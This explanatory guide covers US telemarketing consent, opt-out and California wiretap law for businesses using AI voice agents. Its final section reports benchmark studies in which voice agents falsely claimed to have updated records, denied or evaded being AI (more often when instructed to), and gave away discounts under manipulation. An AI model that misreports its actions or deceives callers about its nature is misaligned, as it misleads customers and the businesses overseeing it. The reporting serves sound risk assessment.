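
The requirement that consent be in writing comes from the FCC, not Congress, and since February 2026 whether it applies has depended partly on where the plaintiff sues. In *Bradford v. Sovereign Pest Control*, a customer had given the company his cell number so that it could contact him. He renewed his service plan four times after receiving its prerecorded calls, according to Nixon Peabody's *Fifth Circuit holds the TCPA does not require prior express written consent* (2026). He then sued, arguing that the calls were telemarketing and that the company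 didn't have his written consent.

The Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, ruled for the company on February 25. Relying on *McLaughlin*, it read the statute without deferring to the FCC and held that spoken consent is enough for prerecorded calls to cell phones, whether or not they sell anything. The court took its definition of express consent from a 1990 law dictionary, which describes consent "requiring no inference or implication", as quoted in JD Supra's *Get it in Writing?*

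The facts don't fit that definition well. Giving a company a phone number is not an explicit agreement to hear recordings. The court relied partly on the customer's years of renewing without protest, according to JD Supra's *Fifth Circuit Limits TCPA Prior Express Written Consent Requirements*, and inferring consent from renewals looks like the kind of inference the dictionary definition excludes. Even if the result is right, it helps a roofing firm calling its own customers much more than one calling people on a purchased list, who have no history with the firm.

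A federal trial court in Maryland followed *Bradford* within a month. In *Bradley v. DentalPlans.com*, the judge had already certified a class and refused to end the case before trial. When the company asked the court to reconsider, the judge rejected the FCC's written-consent standard because Congress had required only express consent. The company won because the plaintiff had agreed to calls while signing up for a dental plan over the phone, and the judge also decertified the class, as Mintz's *Bradford and Bradley* (2026) recounts.

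Not all courts have followed the Fifth Circuit. The Ninth and Eleventh Circuits define consent differently, according to Snell & Wilmer's *Fifth Circuit Holds TCPA Does Not Require Written Consent for Telemarketing Calls*, and lawyers describe the appeals courts as divided. Some of that division may not last, since many older decisions enforced the written standard when judges believed they had to follow the FCC. For now, the FCC's rule remains on the books, and a company calling nationwide cannot choose which court will hear a complaint.

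*Bradford* concerned the voice rule for cell phones, so it did not remove other written requirements, such as the signed agreement needed to call someone on the registry. Snell & Wilmer notes that Texas law still requires written consent in some circumstances, so a Texas roofer could win under federal law and lose under state law over the same call.

A business that relies on spoken consent also has to prove what the person said. A voice agent may make this easier. If a homeowner calls the roofing firm and tells its agent to call her about gutters in the spring, a lawful recording preserves her words and the subject she agreed to discuss, which a note reading "OK to call" would not.

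### Whom the consent names

On a site that compares insurance or roofing quotes, pressing one button can mean agreeing to calls from every company on a list behind a link. In December 2023, the FCC adopted a rule to close what it called the "lead generator loophole". Each seller would have needed a person's separate consent to make automated sales calls. The calls would also have had to relate logically and topically to the website where the person consented, so consent given on a car loan site would not have covered calls about debt consolidation.

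The one-to-one consent rule never took effect. It was due to start on January 27, 2025, but the FCC postponed it for a year on January 24, and the Eleventh Circuit struck it down shortly afterward in *Insurance Marketing Coalition v. FCC*. Congress had not defined "prior express consent", so the court gave the words their ordinary common-law meaning. Morrison Foerster's *Eleventh Circuit Vacates FCC’s TCPA One-to-One Consent Rule* quotes the court as saying that a person "need only clearly and unmistakably" state that he is willing to receive the call. People can do that for several companies at once, or for calls about an unrelated subject. The FCC could implement the statute but could not add conditions that conflicted with it.

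The earlier written-consent rules therefore stayed in force, as Mondaq's *11th Circuit Strikes Down FCC's One-to-One Consent Rule* explains, and one form can still authorize several callers. But a company relying on a long list of "marketing partners" still has to show that the person clearly and unmistakably agreed to its calls. That is difficult if its name was 800th on a list behind a link nobody had to open, and impossible if the lead generator added the name after the person clicked.

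Two other rules still require consent to a specific seller. The FCC's registry rule requires a signed agreement that the person will accept calls from "this seller", and the TSR requires the same kind of agreement for recorded sales messages. As discussed earlier, a voice agent's live replies may fall outside the TSR's provision on recordings, but the registry rule applies regardless of what kind of voice makes the call. The registry rule also allows a seller to call without a signed agreement if the person bought from it within the past 18 months or made an inquiry to it within the past three months. Filling in a form on a lead generator's website is unlikely to count as an inquiry to a roofing firm that the form never mentioned.

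The consent form should name the end business. Consent to hear from the platform, or from the reseller under its white-label brand, does not clearly authorize sales calls for a roofer. If the form names the roofer, the reseller usually does not need separate permission to call on the roofer's behalf.

### Whether it covers an AI voice

A form that says only "a local roofer may call you" does not meet the FCC's standard for written consent, because it does not mention an artificial or prerecorded voice. A form that includes those words probably covers a voice agent, since the FCC has ruled that AI voices count as artificial. The form does not currently have to mention AI.

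The FCC proposed changing that in August 2024. For sales calls, the written agreement would have to say that the person specifically authorized AI-generated calls, and the caller would have to disclose the use of AI at the start of every call. The proposal covers only outgoing calls. The FCC noted that many companies already rely on older consents to make large numbers of artificial-voice calls every day, and asked whether those consents should remain valid indefinitely or for a limited time. It also asked whether separate consents might confuse people, who could receive AI calls they believed they had refused.

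In EPIC's *APA Comments*, the privacy group and allied consumer advocates called the proposal's extra consent and extra disclosure unnecessary for many calls that use generative AI, but strongly supported AI-specific consent for some. The FCC does not appear to have adopted or withdrawn the proposal by early December 2026. In October 2025 it also proposed relaxing the rule on how artificial-voice calls identify the caller, according to Kelley Drye's *Look Who's Calling*. That proposal is also pending, so voice agents must still name the responsible business.

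State laws already require more in some places:

- California requires a live person to introduce many prerecorded calls and ask whether the recipient is willing to listen. Since January 2025, the introduction must also disclose an AI-generated voice. A voice agent that composes its words during the call may not be "prerecorded", so it is unclear how far this reaches.
- Utah requires a business that uses generative AI in a consumer transaction to say so if the customer clearly asks. The current version took effect in May 2025.
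- Maine has required disclosure since September 2025 when a reasonable person might mistake a business's chatbot for a human. The law covers spoken conversations as well as text.
- Florida, like Texas, has its own written-consent rules for certain automated sales calls.

The simplest way to handle these differences is to have the agent say at the start of every call that it is an AI. This takes a few seconds and may lead some people to hang up. It does not replace consent, because an unwanted artificial-voice call is illegal even if the agent says it is an AI.

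On August 31, 2026, the Club for Growth, a conservative group, asked the FCC to allow noncommercial political calls to cell phones using an artificial voice, including an AI voice, without prior consent. *Stop Efforts to Greenlight AI Robocalls Ahead of the Midterms* (Rouzer, 2026) reports that the group proposed a limit of three calls in 30 days and would give callers up to ten days to honor a request to stop. Rouzer objects that the limit would offer little protection because many campaigns and committees could each make their own calls.

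The group's president, David McIntosh, argued that political speech deserves at least the protection the FCC gives calls about deliveries and doctor's appointments. Anna Gomez, the only Democrat among the FCC's three commissioners, told the Associated Press that she opposed the request and predicted "a tsunami of robocalls and misinformation". McIntosh has a point about consistency, but people usually already have some connection with the company delivering a package and may have none with a political committee.

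The comment period closed on October 19, and EPIC, which opposes the petition, reported no decision in an October 30 update. The midterm elections have since passed, and the FCC does not appear to have ruled. Approval would not help a roofing firm, because the petition excludes commercial calls.

### Who can prove it

A lead generator usually knows more about consent than anyone who buys from it, and each resale makes the evidence harder to check. Suppose the homeowner's form passes from a website to an aggregator, then to a lead broker, then to the reseller. The website may have saved the page as she saw it, but the aggregator buys only her details and a statement that she agreed. The broker removes the website's name so that the reseller can't buy directly from the source. By the time the voice agent calls, the record may show only that she "opted in", not that she agreed to calls from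 40 specific companies about roof repair.

The original form may also have been misleading. The FTC's cases describe websites that attracted people with one thing and collected their agreement to another. The government's allegations, and the plaintiff's in the private QuoteWizard case, ended in these amounts:

| Company | What allegedly drew people in, or how the company got the lead | Outcome |
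|---|---|---|
| Fluent, lead generator | Free rewards and job openings | $2.5 million penalty in 2023 |
| Response Tree, lead generator | Mortgage refinancing and other offers, on more than 50 websites | $7 million judgment in 2024, suspended because it could not pay |
| QuoteWizard, insurance-lead company | Bought a lead from a car website that the plaintiff denied using | $19 million class settlement |
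| MediaAlpha, lead generator | Health insurance quotes, on sites that suggested a link to government programs | $45 million settlement in 2025 |
| Assurance IQ, seller of health plans | Claims that limited plans were comprehensive coverage | $100 million settlement in 2025 |

Assurance IQ made the largest payment, but the FTC's case against it was mainly about how it described its health plans, so the amount is weak evidence of what bad consent costs. The case still shows why a business should read the advertisement and the form as well as the sales script. A homeowner who thinks she is applying for a government repair grant has not clearly agreed to hear a roofer's offer, however carefully the agent words it.

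The case against QuoteWizard is the closest parallel for a business that buys leads. Joseph Mantha, whose number was on the registry, sued the company over text messages. QuoteWizard said he had filled in a form on a car website, but Mantha denied visiting the site, and the supposed consent had passed through several companies before reaching QuoteWizard. QuoteWizard settled for more than seven times Fluent's penalty. The amount does not establish what a jury would have found, but it shows how expensive it can be to rely on someone else's form.

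A private case, *Berman v. Freedom Financial Network* (2022), also involved Fluent's forms, on two of its websites that offered rewards such as gift cards. Each had a large, bright "continue" button. The statement that the visitor accepted the site's terms was in tiny gray print, and its links did not look like links. The Ninth Circuit held that people who clicked the button had not agreed to the terms.

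The Sixth Circuit reached the opposite result in *Dahdah v. Rocket Mortgage* (2026). A man looking for refinancing options had repeatedly clicked a button on Rocket's site, near text saying that clicking meant accepting the linked terms, which included consent to calls. The court decided that a reasonably prudent internet user would have noticed the terms, according to *TCPA Tracker* (2026), a litigation digest. Both courts were deciding whether the user had agreed to arbitration, not whether the calls were legal. But companies often rely on the same click as consent to calls, and both results depended on the design of the page.

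The reseller needs a copy of the page as it looked on the day the person filled in the form, including the partner list, because a spreadsheet row doesn't show details such as font size. It also needs a record of the phone number entered and each company that sold the lead. Before buying 20,000 leads, someone at the agency can fill in the form with a spare phone number. If that number starts getting unrelated calls, such as ones about car warranties, the other leads probably have the same problem.

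A genuine consent record can also become outdated, because phone companies reassign numbers and the previous owner's consent does not carry over to the new owner. Callers can check the FCC's Reassigned Numbers Database, which shows whether a number may have been reassigned since a given date. The check works only if the record includes a reliable date of consent.

### Whether the person has withdrawn it

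Until November 25, 2026, callers had to accept a request to stop in any reasonable form. They may now limit people to one or more of three ways to withdraw consent: an automated voice or key-press option during the call, standard words such as "stop" in reply to a text, or a website or phone number for opt-outs. The caller must clearly disclose the chosen method on the call or in the text. A caller that doesn't choose one must still honor any reasonable request, according to the law firm Wiley's *FCC Revises TCPA Rules for Informational Calls, Seeks Comment on Further Changes* (2026).

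The other main change concerns which calls an opt-out covers. If a homeowner opts out of appointment reminders, the roofing firm may keep sending other informational calls, such as storm-damage alerts she signed up for. If the FCC had not changed course, a broader "revoke all" rule would have made her opt-out cover both from January 31, 2027. Banks and consumer groups had warned that people who stopped one kind of message might lose others they wanted, such as fraud alerts. But opting out of a sales call withdraws consent to all future telemarketing from that caller.

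Despite the first change, existing opt-out requirements for telemarketing would stay in place, according to the FCC's *Rules and Regulations Implementing the Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991* (2026), the September draft of the order. An artificial-voice sales call must therefore still offer an automated voice or key-press opt-out that adds the number to the seller's do-not-call list and ends the call. A voice agent could probably serve as its own voice option if it reliably recognizes opt-out requests and acts on them, but a roofer cannot replace that option with a web page.

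Suppose the firm makes a key press the only way to withdraw consent, and a homeowner ignores that instruction and tells the agent never to call again. Under the new rule, the firm could argue that she has not withdrawn her consent to artificial-voice calls. But separate do-not-call rules under the TCPA and the TSR apply when someone tells a telemarketer to stop. The firm would be reckless to rely on the key-press rule and keep calling her when it has a transcript of her saying no.

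A court might not accept the exclusive-method rule. In *Gager v. Dell* (2013), the Third Circuit held, relying on the common law, that people can withdraw consent under the TCPA, and a court struck down the one-to-one rule because it departed from the ordinary meaning of consent. A plaintiff could argue that a rule letting a company ignore a plain "no" also departs from that meaning. The company's best answer is that people accepted the method when they agreed to the calls, which is a stronger argument if the original form mentioned the method. The Second Circuit took a different view of withdrawal in *Reyes v. Lincoln Automotive* (2017), holding that a person could not unilaterally withdraw consent given as part of a binding contract.

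Industry had a practical reason for wanting exclusive opt-out methods. One commenter told the FCC that some litigants use ambiguous phrases instead of clear opt-out instructions so that automated systems will miss the request. That complaint is more persuasive for software that recognizes only the word "stop" than for a voice agent sold as able to hold a conversation. A company that relies on its agent to schedule appointments in ordinary conversation will have trouble explaining why the agent missed a request like "please leave me alone".

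### How an opt-out gets lost

The law requires callers to honor a request to stop calling within a reasonable time, and never more than ten business days. An agent that tries a number every weekday could call ten more times in that period. A reasonable time may be much shorter for software that can update a list in seconds. The FCC is asking whether to reduce the maximum, perhaps to seven business days.

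The request has to travel from one conversation to every company that might call the homeowner again for the roofing firm. It can fail at each step:

| Step | What should happen | How the request gets lost |
|---|---|---|
| Homeowner to agent | The software recognizes a request to stop | It labels "don't bother me again" as "not interested today" and schedules another call |
| Agent to platform | The platform blocks the number | The agent promises to remove her, but the promise exists only in the transcript |
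| Platform to reseller | The reseller blocks the number in all of the firm's campaigns | The block covers one campaign, or the reseller also uses a second platform |
| Reseller to roofing firm | The firm adds the number to its own do-not-call list | The firm receives only bookings and never learns of the request |
| Roofing firm to its other callers | Staff and other agencies stop calling | Another agency already has an older copy of the list |
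| Reseller to lead generator | The lead generator stops selling her details as a willing contact for the firm | A broker sells the same lead back next month with a new date |

The second failure is particular to voice agents. A language model can politely confirm a request to stop calling even if the software behind it has changed nothing. The transcript alone would look correct, but a tester can catch the failure by asking the agent to stop calling, then checking the suppression list and trying to schedule another call to the same number.

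A request to stop can also fail to get from the business to the vendor placing its calls. If the plaintiff's account in *Baus* is right, his request reached a human at the insurance agency but not the lead vendor that was calling him. The agency's staff would have needed a way to block his number in the vendor's system.

Because a sales-call opt-out must go onto the seller's list, a platform's private list is not enough when a roofer uses more than one agency. When a homeowner opts out of the roofer's calls, the platform does not ordinarily have to block her for every other customer it serves, because she may still want reminders from her dentist.

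It is harder to tell which affiliated companies a request covers. Under the current rule, it covers an affiliate only if the person would reasonably expect it to, given the name the caller used and the product offered. A homeowner who refuses calls from "Smith Roofing" might also expect to stop hearing from "Smith Gutters", but perhaps not from a pool company with the same owner. Banks, debt collectors and consumer advocates have jointly proposed treating an affiliate or division as a separate caller if it obtains its own consent and always uses its own name. Neither this proposal nor the shorter deadline has changed the rules yet. The FCC was taking initial comments on both until November 25 and replies until December 28, 2026.

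If an agent introduces itself by a neutral name such as "the home improvement center", the homeowner cannot tell whose calls she is refusing. The cautious reading is that she has refused the center and every roofer it was calling for. If the reseller blocks only the roofer who was buying leads that day and later calls her for another, it is relying on a distinction between roofers that it hid from her.

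Whoever controls the suppression list also needs to keep it when vendors change. The FCC's rules require a telemarketer to honor a do-not-call request for five years, and a small firm may go through several marketing agencies in that time. If the list stays in the first agency's account, the next agency will start with the old customer file and call people who asked the firm to stop.

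## Checking whether the AI vendor may listen to and record the call

Permission to call a homeowner does not cover recording her or letting another company listen. Even if she phones the roofing firm herself, the platform that answers in the firm's name may face a wiretap claim. Wiretap laws are meant to stop secret listening to other people's conversations, and a white-label platform can look a lot like a secret listener because its name never comes up on the call.

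### The laws on listening and recording

The federal Wiretap Act generally lets a company intercept a call if one party has consented, so the roofing firm's own consent is usually enough. California is one of about a dozen states that generally require everyone's consent. In *Kearney v. Salomon Smith Barney* (2006), the California Supreme Court applied the state's law to a brokerage whose Georgia office recorded calls with Californians, so a roofer in another state isn't automatically exempt.

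Three sections of the California Invasion of Privacy Act (CIPA), which dates from 1967, matter most for voice agents:

| Law | What it forbids | Whose consent avoids a violation | Does it reach the business on the call? |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIPA section 631 | Tapping a phone line, or reading a communication in transit | Everyone's | Not for listening, but possibly for helping an outside listener |
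| CIPA section 632 | Recording or eavesdropping on a confidential conversation | Everyone's | Yes |
| CIPA section 632.7 | Recording certain calls that involve a cell or cordless phone, confidential or not | Everyone's | Yes |
| Federal Wiretap Act | Intercepting the contents of a call | One party's | Only if its purpose is a crime or tort |

A person can sue under CIPA for $5,000 per violation or three times her actual losses, whichever is greater, even if she lost nothing. If a roofing firm's agent unlawfully recorded 400 calls from Californians, the claims could reach $2 million. Under the TCPA, 400 illegal calls would come to $200,000 at the basic rate of $500 each.

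The business that hired the vendor can also be sued. Section 631 covers anyone who "aids, agrees with, employs, or conspires with" an eavesdropper, and Squire Patton Boggs' *Extra Large PII-zza* (2025) warns companies that use AI phone assistants about this risk. According to the National Law Review's *PIZZA PRIVACY PROBLEM*, one suit in Michigan on behalf of California customers names both Domino's and the company whose software answered its phones.

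Section 632 protects a conversation only if someone in it reasonably expects that nobody is overhearing or recording it. A clear recording notice at the start therefore makes a section 632 claim much harder to win. Without that notice, a company can break the law by recording its own calls. A California appeals court held that sections 632 and 632.7 apply even to a recording of only one side of the conversation, according to Midpage's *Gruber v. Yelp Inc.*

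Section 632.7 may not cover many voice agents. It lists pairs of devices, such as a cell phone and a landline. On June 23, 2026, a federal magistrate judge ruled for Papa John's and its call-center operator because the center's computers, which made calls over the internet, were not among the listed devices. Daily Journal's *Federal judge limits California call-recording law to traditional phones* (2026) quotes her as saying the statute "requires a covered device at both ends". A server running a voice agent seems even less like a landline phone than a computer used by a person with a headset. But in *Gruber*, a state appeals court treated internet calling as a factual question, and state trial judges have more reason to follow that court than to follow a federal magistrate judge.

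The federal act's one-party rule also has an exception, under which consent is no defense if someone intercepts a call "for the purpose of committing any criminal or tortious act". In *Chamberlain v. Granola*, a suit over a meeting notetaker, the plaintiff argues that the alleged violations of CIPA and other laws meet this condition, as Bleicher and Landis explain. If that argument succeeded, it would bring California's stricter rule into federal law. But the exception requires a crime or tort independent of the interception, and courts have been reluctant to find one. Inside Class Actions' *Court Dismisses Federal Wiretap Claim Premised on Crime-Tort Exception* (2026) reports that in March 2026 a federal court in Washington dismissed a claim that the health provider PeaceHealth had let outside software capture patients' website activity. Inside Class Actions' *Another Federal Court Dismisses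 Wiretapping Claims Premised on Crime-Tort Exception* (2026) describes a similar case in which patients had not alleged enough to meet the exception's demanding test of intent. A roofer that records calls to book inspections is unlikely to fall within the exception.

### Tape recorder or eavesdropper

Section 631 does not stop a party from listening to its own conversation. The main dispute is whether a vendor shares that protection. Judge Susan Illston of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California traced the disagreement to two old cases in her 2025 order in *Taylor v. ConverseNow Technologies*. In *Rogers v. Ulrich* (1975), a man who taped his own phone call and later played it to others had not violated section 631, because the other person knew he was listening. In *Ribas v. Clark* (1985), a woman had someone else listen secretly to her call with her ex-husband, and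 the California Supreme Court let his claim against the listener proceed.

The extension test treats a vendor as part of the business, like Ulrich's tape recorder, unless the vendor uses the conversation for its own purposes. The leading case is *Graham v. Noom* (2021), about software that replayed visitors' clicks and keystrokes on a website. The software company stored the data and let its client analyze it, but the plaintiffs did not allege that the company itself used the data. A sensible argument for this test is that if a business may tape its own call, it should not matter much whether it owns or rents the recorder, and that almost any company that stores data could, in theory, misuse it.

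Under the capability test, a vendor is an outsider if it could use the conversation for its own purposes, such as training a model, even if it never does. The court in *Javier v. Assurance IQ* (2023) found support for this test in the wording of section 631, where one clause forbids reading a communication and another forbids using the information. If reading were illegal only when the vendor also used what it read, the clause on use would be largely redundant. The court also noted that the *Ribas* court had not considered what the secret listener meant to do with the information.

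The argument from the wording is persuasive, but *Ribas* supports a broader rule than the capability test, because the court did not consider what the listener was capable of doing. On that reasoning, any separate company that hears the call could be an eavesdropper. Some judges have asked only whether the vendor is a separate company, an approach Judge Illston found "less helpful". The capability test is better understood as a compromise, since it can exempt a vendor that cannot use what it hears.

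Even where the capability test applies, a plaintiff must still prove that the vendor read or tried to read the communication in transit. In *Gutierrez v. Converse* (2025), a case about a shoe company's website chat, the Ninth Circuit ruled against a plaintiff whose evidence showed at most that the vendor could read her messages, according to Mayer Brown (2025). The ruling helps a voice agent vendor much less than a company that only stores messages, because the agent's software has to process what the homeowner says during the call to answer her.

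### The vendors' own documents

In *Ambriz v. Google*, customers of companies including Verizon and Home Depot said they had not agreed to let Google transcribe and analyze their service calls. Google's software can answer a call itself or suggest replies to a human agent. The judge dismissed an earlier version of the suit in 2024 but let the revised one proceed on February 10, 2025. ZwillGen's *Federal Judge Allows Google Customer Service AI Class Action to Proceed* (2025) says the judge relied on Google's terms, which allowed it to use call data for its own purposes with the business client's permission. Under the capability test, those terms suggested that Google was able to use the data that way, though Google could reasonably see the need for permission as a limit on its rights. When Google also argued that its software, not the company, had done the listening, the judge answered that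 a corporation acts through its technology.

*Taylor* is closer to the roofing firm's situation because a voice agent handled the order. Eliza Taylor phoned a Domino's in Delano, California, and gave her name, address and card details to an automated voice that thanked her for calling Domino's. She says she did not know that the voice belonged to ConverseNow, whose software was used in more than a thousand restaurants. ConverseNow said on its website that by processing millions of conversations, "our self-learning system evolves even faster every day", and in its privacy policy that it used information to improve its products and advertisements.

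On August 11, 2025, Illston refused to dismiss Taylor's claims under sections 631 and 632. ConverseNow argued that it was a party to the call because Domino's had routed it to ConverseNow's servers, but Illston pointed out that customers thought they were talking to Domino's. ConverseNow also argued that there was no privacy interest in "pepperoni, sausage, or mushrooms", but the complaint was about Taylor's address and card number, and Illston held that sharing such details was enough to allege a confidential conversation. The same argument could apply to a roofing company's voice agent that takes an address and a deposit over the phone.

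*Valencia v. Invoca* applied the capability test to software that did not speak on the call. AT&T customers alleged that Invoca recorded their conversations with human agents and turned them into reports and searchable transcripts. On November 17, 2025, Judge Hernán Vera of the federal court in Los Angeles let the case continue because the plaintiffs had adequately alleged that Invoca used the calls for its own purposes, according to Bloomberg Law's *AT&T Subscribers Advance Invoca Suit Over Recorded Client Calls* (2025). Invoca's terms, as described in a separate suit over calls to a hospice provider, allowed it to use data "to optimize and improve Services or otherwise operate Invoca's business", and the last phrase could cover almost any use. *Recent GenAI Class Actions Build on Early Successes and Break New Ground* (Farley and Saladrigas, 2026) explains that Vera considered the alleged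 capability sufficient, although the plaintiffs also alleged actual use.

Similar wording helped the vendor in *Lisota v. Heartland Dental, LLC*, which involved only federal law. Megan Lisota called a dental clinic that got administrative services from Heartland, which had hired RingCentral. RingCentral's software transcribed calls, summarized them and analyzed the speakers' tone. In January 2026, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois dismissed her claim because the federal act exempts a communications provider acting "in the ordinary course of its business". RingCentral marketed an "AI-powered business communications platform", so Judge Lindsay Jenkins reasoned that listening and transcribing were part of the service it sold, and that training its algorithms on calls was at least incidental to that service. Jenkins dismissed the amended case on July 24, this time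 without leave to file again, according to Becker's Dental's *Judge dismisses AI lawsuit against Heartland Dental*.

A statement that a vendor learns from its calls may be harmless under federal law but damaging under CIPA. *Lisota* may also be less useful to other vendors, because Lisota accepted that RingCentral was a communications provider, and it is less clear that a company supplying only a language model would qualify. Jenkins also distinguished improving the phone service from using private messages to sell advertising.

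In *Thompson v. SoundHound AI* (2026), a California woman makes similar allegations about a call to Chipotle. She alleges that SoundHound's agent transcribed the call and took her name and card details, and that the company kept the information to improve its models. She quotes SoundHound's privacy policy as evidence that it was using calls for its own purposes. Thompson heard that the call "will be recorded", but she says this notice didn't tell her an outside AI company was receiving it. Bleicher and Landis suggest that she left out a federal claim to improve her chances of staying in state court, where it can be easier to show the kind of harm needed to sue. No court has decided whether her allegations are true.

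In *Ambriz*, *Taylor* and *Valencia*, the courts decided only that the plaintiffs had alleged enough to continue. In August 2026, Google was again asking the court to dismiss revised claims in *Ambriz*, according to MLex's *Google must face amended US claims in wiretap case, plaintiffs say* (2026). In July, the law professor Ari Waldman told the Daily Journal that he expected appeals courts to bring some clarity in 2027 (*Recent rulings narrow reach of CIPA, but broader privacy fight continues*, 2026). Until then, a company taking calls from Californians should plan for courts to apply the capability test.

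### Following the audio through a white-label chain

The roofing firm may have a contract only with its reseller, while several other companies handle the homeowner's words. Someone has to identify all of them before the agent takes calls:

| Company | What it ordinarily receives | What to find out |
|---|---|---|
| Platform | Audio and transcripts | What it keeps, for how long, and whether calls for one customer improve the product for others |
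| Speech-recognition provider | The homeowner's voice | Whether it stores audio or trains on it |
| Language-model provider | The transcript and the prompt | Whether the platform's account allows training |
| Voice provider | The agent's replies as text | Whether it keeps them, since a reply may repeat her name and address |
| Reseller | Recordings and transcripts on a dashboard | Whether it uses one client's calls to improve another client's prompts |

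The reseller is easy to overlook in this check. An agency that studies a roofer's transcripts to write better prompts for its other clients is using those calls for its own business, which could be a problem even under the extension test.

The answers should come from the current terms, account settings and privacy policies as well as from the sales representative. Farley and Saladrigas note that plaintiffs' lawyers search vendors' marketing for statements about training and use published customer lists to find future defendants. A contract that forbids training won't look convincing if the vendor's website says that every call improves the software.

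*Lisota* also raised the question of whether the clinic, if its own staff took the call, consented to RingCentral's listening merely by hiring Heartland, which then hired RingCentral. Jenkins did not have to decide this, and said it depended on agency and authority, which neither side had briefed. The roofing firm can reduce the uncertainty by consenting in writing to each vendor that receives its calls. That would help with the federal one-party rule, but in California the homeowner must consent too.

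### What a ban on training achieves

Under the extension test, a contract that bars a vendor from using calls for its own purposes should be a strong defense, provided the vendor obeys it. The ban has to cover more than model training, because a vendor that mines transcripts for market research is also using the calls for its own purposes, even if it trains no models on them. The same limits must appear in the platform's contracts with its model providers, because the reseller's promise to the roofer does not bind those providers.

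The benefit is less certain under the capability test. Google's terms required a client's permission, yet the suit went ahead. A flat ban would be better because nobody could grant permission. According to Illston, the judge in an early ruling in *Yockey v. Salesforce* accepted the capability test but found that the plaintiff had not shown that Salesforce could use a health provider's chats except to pass them to the provider. The claim survived only after the plaintiff added details about AI training. A vendor could cite the first ruling to argue that a real contractual ban removes the capability.

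A plaintiff would answer that a company may still be able to use call data in ways its contract forbids. In *Gladstone v. Amazon Web Services*, about calls to Capital One, a judge observed there was no evidence that Amazon's call software was incapable of using the data for another purpose. Technical limits therefore matter as well as contractual ones. A model provider that deletes audio as soon as it has transcribed it has far less data to misuse, though the firm may need the platform to keep a copy as evidence.

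Barring the vendor from training on calls does not defeat a claim of secret recording under section 632 or 632.7, because those sections apply regardless of how the recording is later used. Wilson Sonsini recommends either barring the vendor from using calls for training and product improvement or telling callers that a third party operates the agent, but warns that some courts may require both. Doing both costs little compared with liability of $5,000 a call.

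### What the opening notice must say

No ruling has set the exact wording of a sufficient notice. "This call may be recorded" helps with section 632 but doesn't tell the caller that another company is listening, which is the fact that matters most under section 631. The roofer's assistant would do better to open with "This is Smith Roofing's AI assistant. An outside company runs it and records and analyzes this call." If any vendor uses the call to train AI, the notice should include that too.

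The law is unsettled on whether the notice must name the platform. Wilson Sonsini advises disclosing that a third party operates the agent, but does not say the notice must name it. Naming the platform is safer because it leaves less room to argue about which company the homeowner agreed to. In *Ambriz*, the plaintiffs contend that Google cannot claim consent through its clients' policies. The reseller's brand is a poor substitute. If the agent says "powered by BrightCall" but a different company keeps the recordings, the notice has identified the wrong listener. A reseller that insists on hiding the platform's name should at least accept the words "an outside company", and its contract should not stop the roofer from saying more.

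Loeb & Loeb's *Defeating the CIPA Call-Recording Wave* (2026) recommends playing an unskippable notice before a live agent or vendor joins the line. This is awkward when the vendor's software answers the phone. The firm can play the notice from its own phone menu before forwarding the call, or the platform can finish the notice before it turns on recording and speech recognition. When the agent places the call, it should give the notice and name the responsible business in its first sentences.

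If a homeowner objects to an outside company listening, the agent should either transfer her to a person on a line the platform does not monitor or end the call without taking further details. The platform may be able to stop recording, but its software must still process what she says to continue the conversation.

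## Deciding who answers for what the agent says and does unscripted

A dialer plays a recording the customer loads, so a person has chosen every word before the phone rings. A reseller can script a voice agent's opening notice for every call, but the agent generates almost everything after it during the call. It may offer a discount the roofing firm never approved, deny being an AI, or keep selling after the homeowner has said no.

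When a human telemarketer goes off script, a person has chosen the words, and the legal question is which company that person was working for. No person chooses the words a voice agent improvises. The roofing firm supplied the prices, the reseller wrote the prompt, the platform picked the model, and the model provider trained it. Each can truthfully say that it never told the agent to offer 30% off.

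### How often voice agents get things wrong

*τ-Voice* (Ray, Dhandhania and colleagues, 2026) tested voice systems from OpenAI, Google and xAI on 278 customer-service tasks, such as exchanging a purchase or changing a flight. Each system spoke with a simulated customer and passed a task only if the company's records ended up correct. The systems completed 31% to 51% of the tasks with clear audio, and 26% to 38% with background noise, varied accents and interruptions. GPT-5, working in text, completed 85%. Two reviewers studied 91 failures on selected tasks and blamed the voice agent for 77 of them, including 12 in which it made something up. One agent said "I've updated your shipping address" without having changed anything.

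*EVA-Bench* (Bogavelli, Gauthier Melançon and colleagues, 2026) measured rule-breaking more directly than task failure does. The researchers ran 12 voice systems through 213 simulated calls, five times each. A language model scored how faithfully each agent kept to its instructions, the company's policies and the facts it had looked up. Scores ran from 0 to 1, with 0.5 counting as a pass, and the systems' averages ranged from 0.13 to 0.75. GPT-Realtime-1.5 completed 74% of its tasks, more than any other system, but averaged only 0.36 for faithfulness. It often reached the right result but made an error along the way. Misstating a fee would be such an error.

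Newer systems have not closed the gap. *DuplexWorld* (Bhosale, Rajgarhia and colleagues, 2026) tested five commercial systems in 3,825 simulated conversations, and the best succeeded on 49% of first attempts. Its tasks differ from those in *τ-Voice*, so comparing the two results doesn't show whether the technology has improved. None of these three benchmarks includes Gemini 3.8 Live or Grok Voice 3.0, which *μ-Bench* (2026) lists among current commercial systems. The figures are therefore a better guide to the kinds of error to expect than to the error rate of a product bought today.

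Whether an agent admits to being an AI depends heavily on its instructions. For *RealityTest* (2026), UK government researchers gave six speech models a role, such as a bank's customer service agent, and played them recordings of people asking directly whether they were talking to an AI. The models said they were between 10% and 57% of the time. Evasive answers counted as failures, so not every failure was a lie. The researchers then added the sentence "Never say you are AI" to the prompt for the three best speech models and the three best text models, and disclosure fell to between 3% and 27%. They also found that only 31% of people in a doubtful conversation would ask directly, which limits the protection from laws like Utah's that require an answer only when the customer clearly asks.

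The best-known evidence that AI agents invent discounts comes from Anthropic's vending machine experiment. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes how the company had its model Claude run a small shop in its office, where it sold metal cubes below cost and gave employees steep discounts when they asked. An improved version did much better there, but at the *Wall Street Journal* it lost more than $1,000 and gave away a PlayStation 5. People at both offices could manipulate it easily, and homeowners who want a cheaper roof have a strong incentive to try.

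Real sales conversations have produced much lower error rates. *Selling in the Wild* (2026) reports a field trial of written sales chats in which auditors found unsupported claims in 0.15% of turns by Javo, an agent trained for selling, and 0.56% of turns by a general-purpose model. Javo made no unauthorized offers, and the general-purpose model made three. Even low rates of unsupported claims add up over a long call. If a voice agent had error rates in the same range and spoke fifteen times per call, and its errors fell at random, about 2% to 8% of its calls would contain an unsupported claim. For a reseller whose agent talked to 20,000 homeowners, that would be roughly 450 to 1,600 calls.

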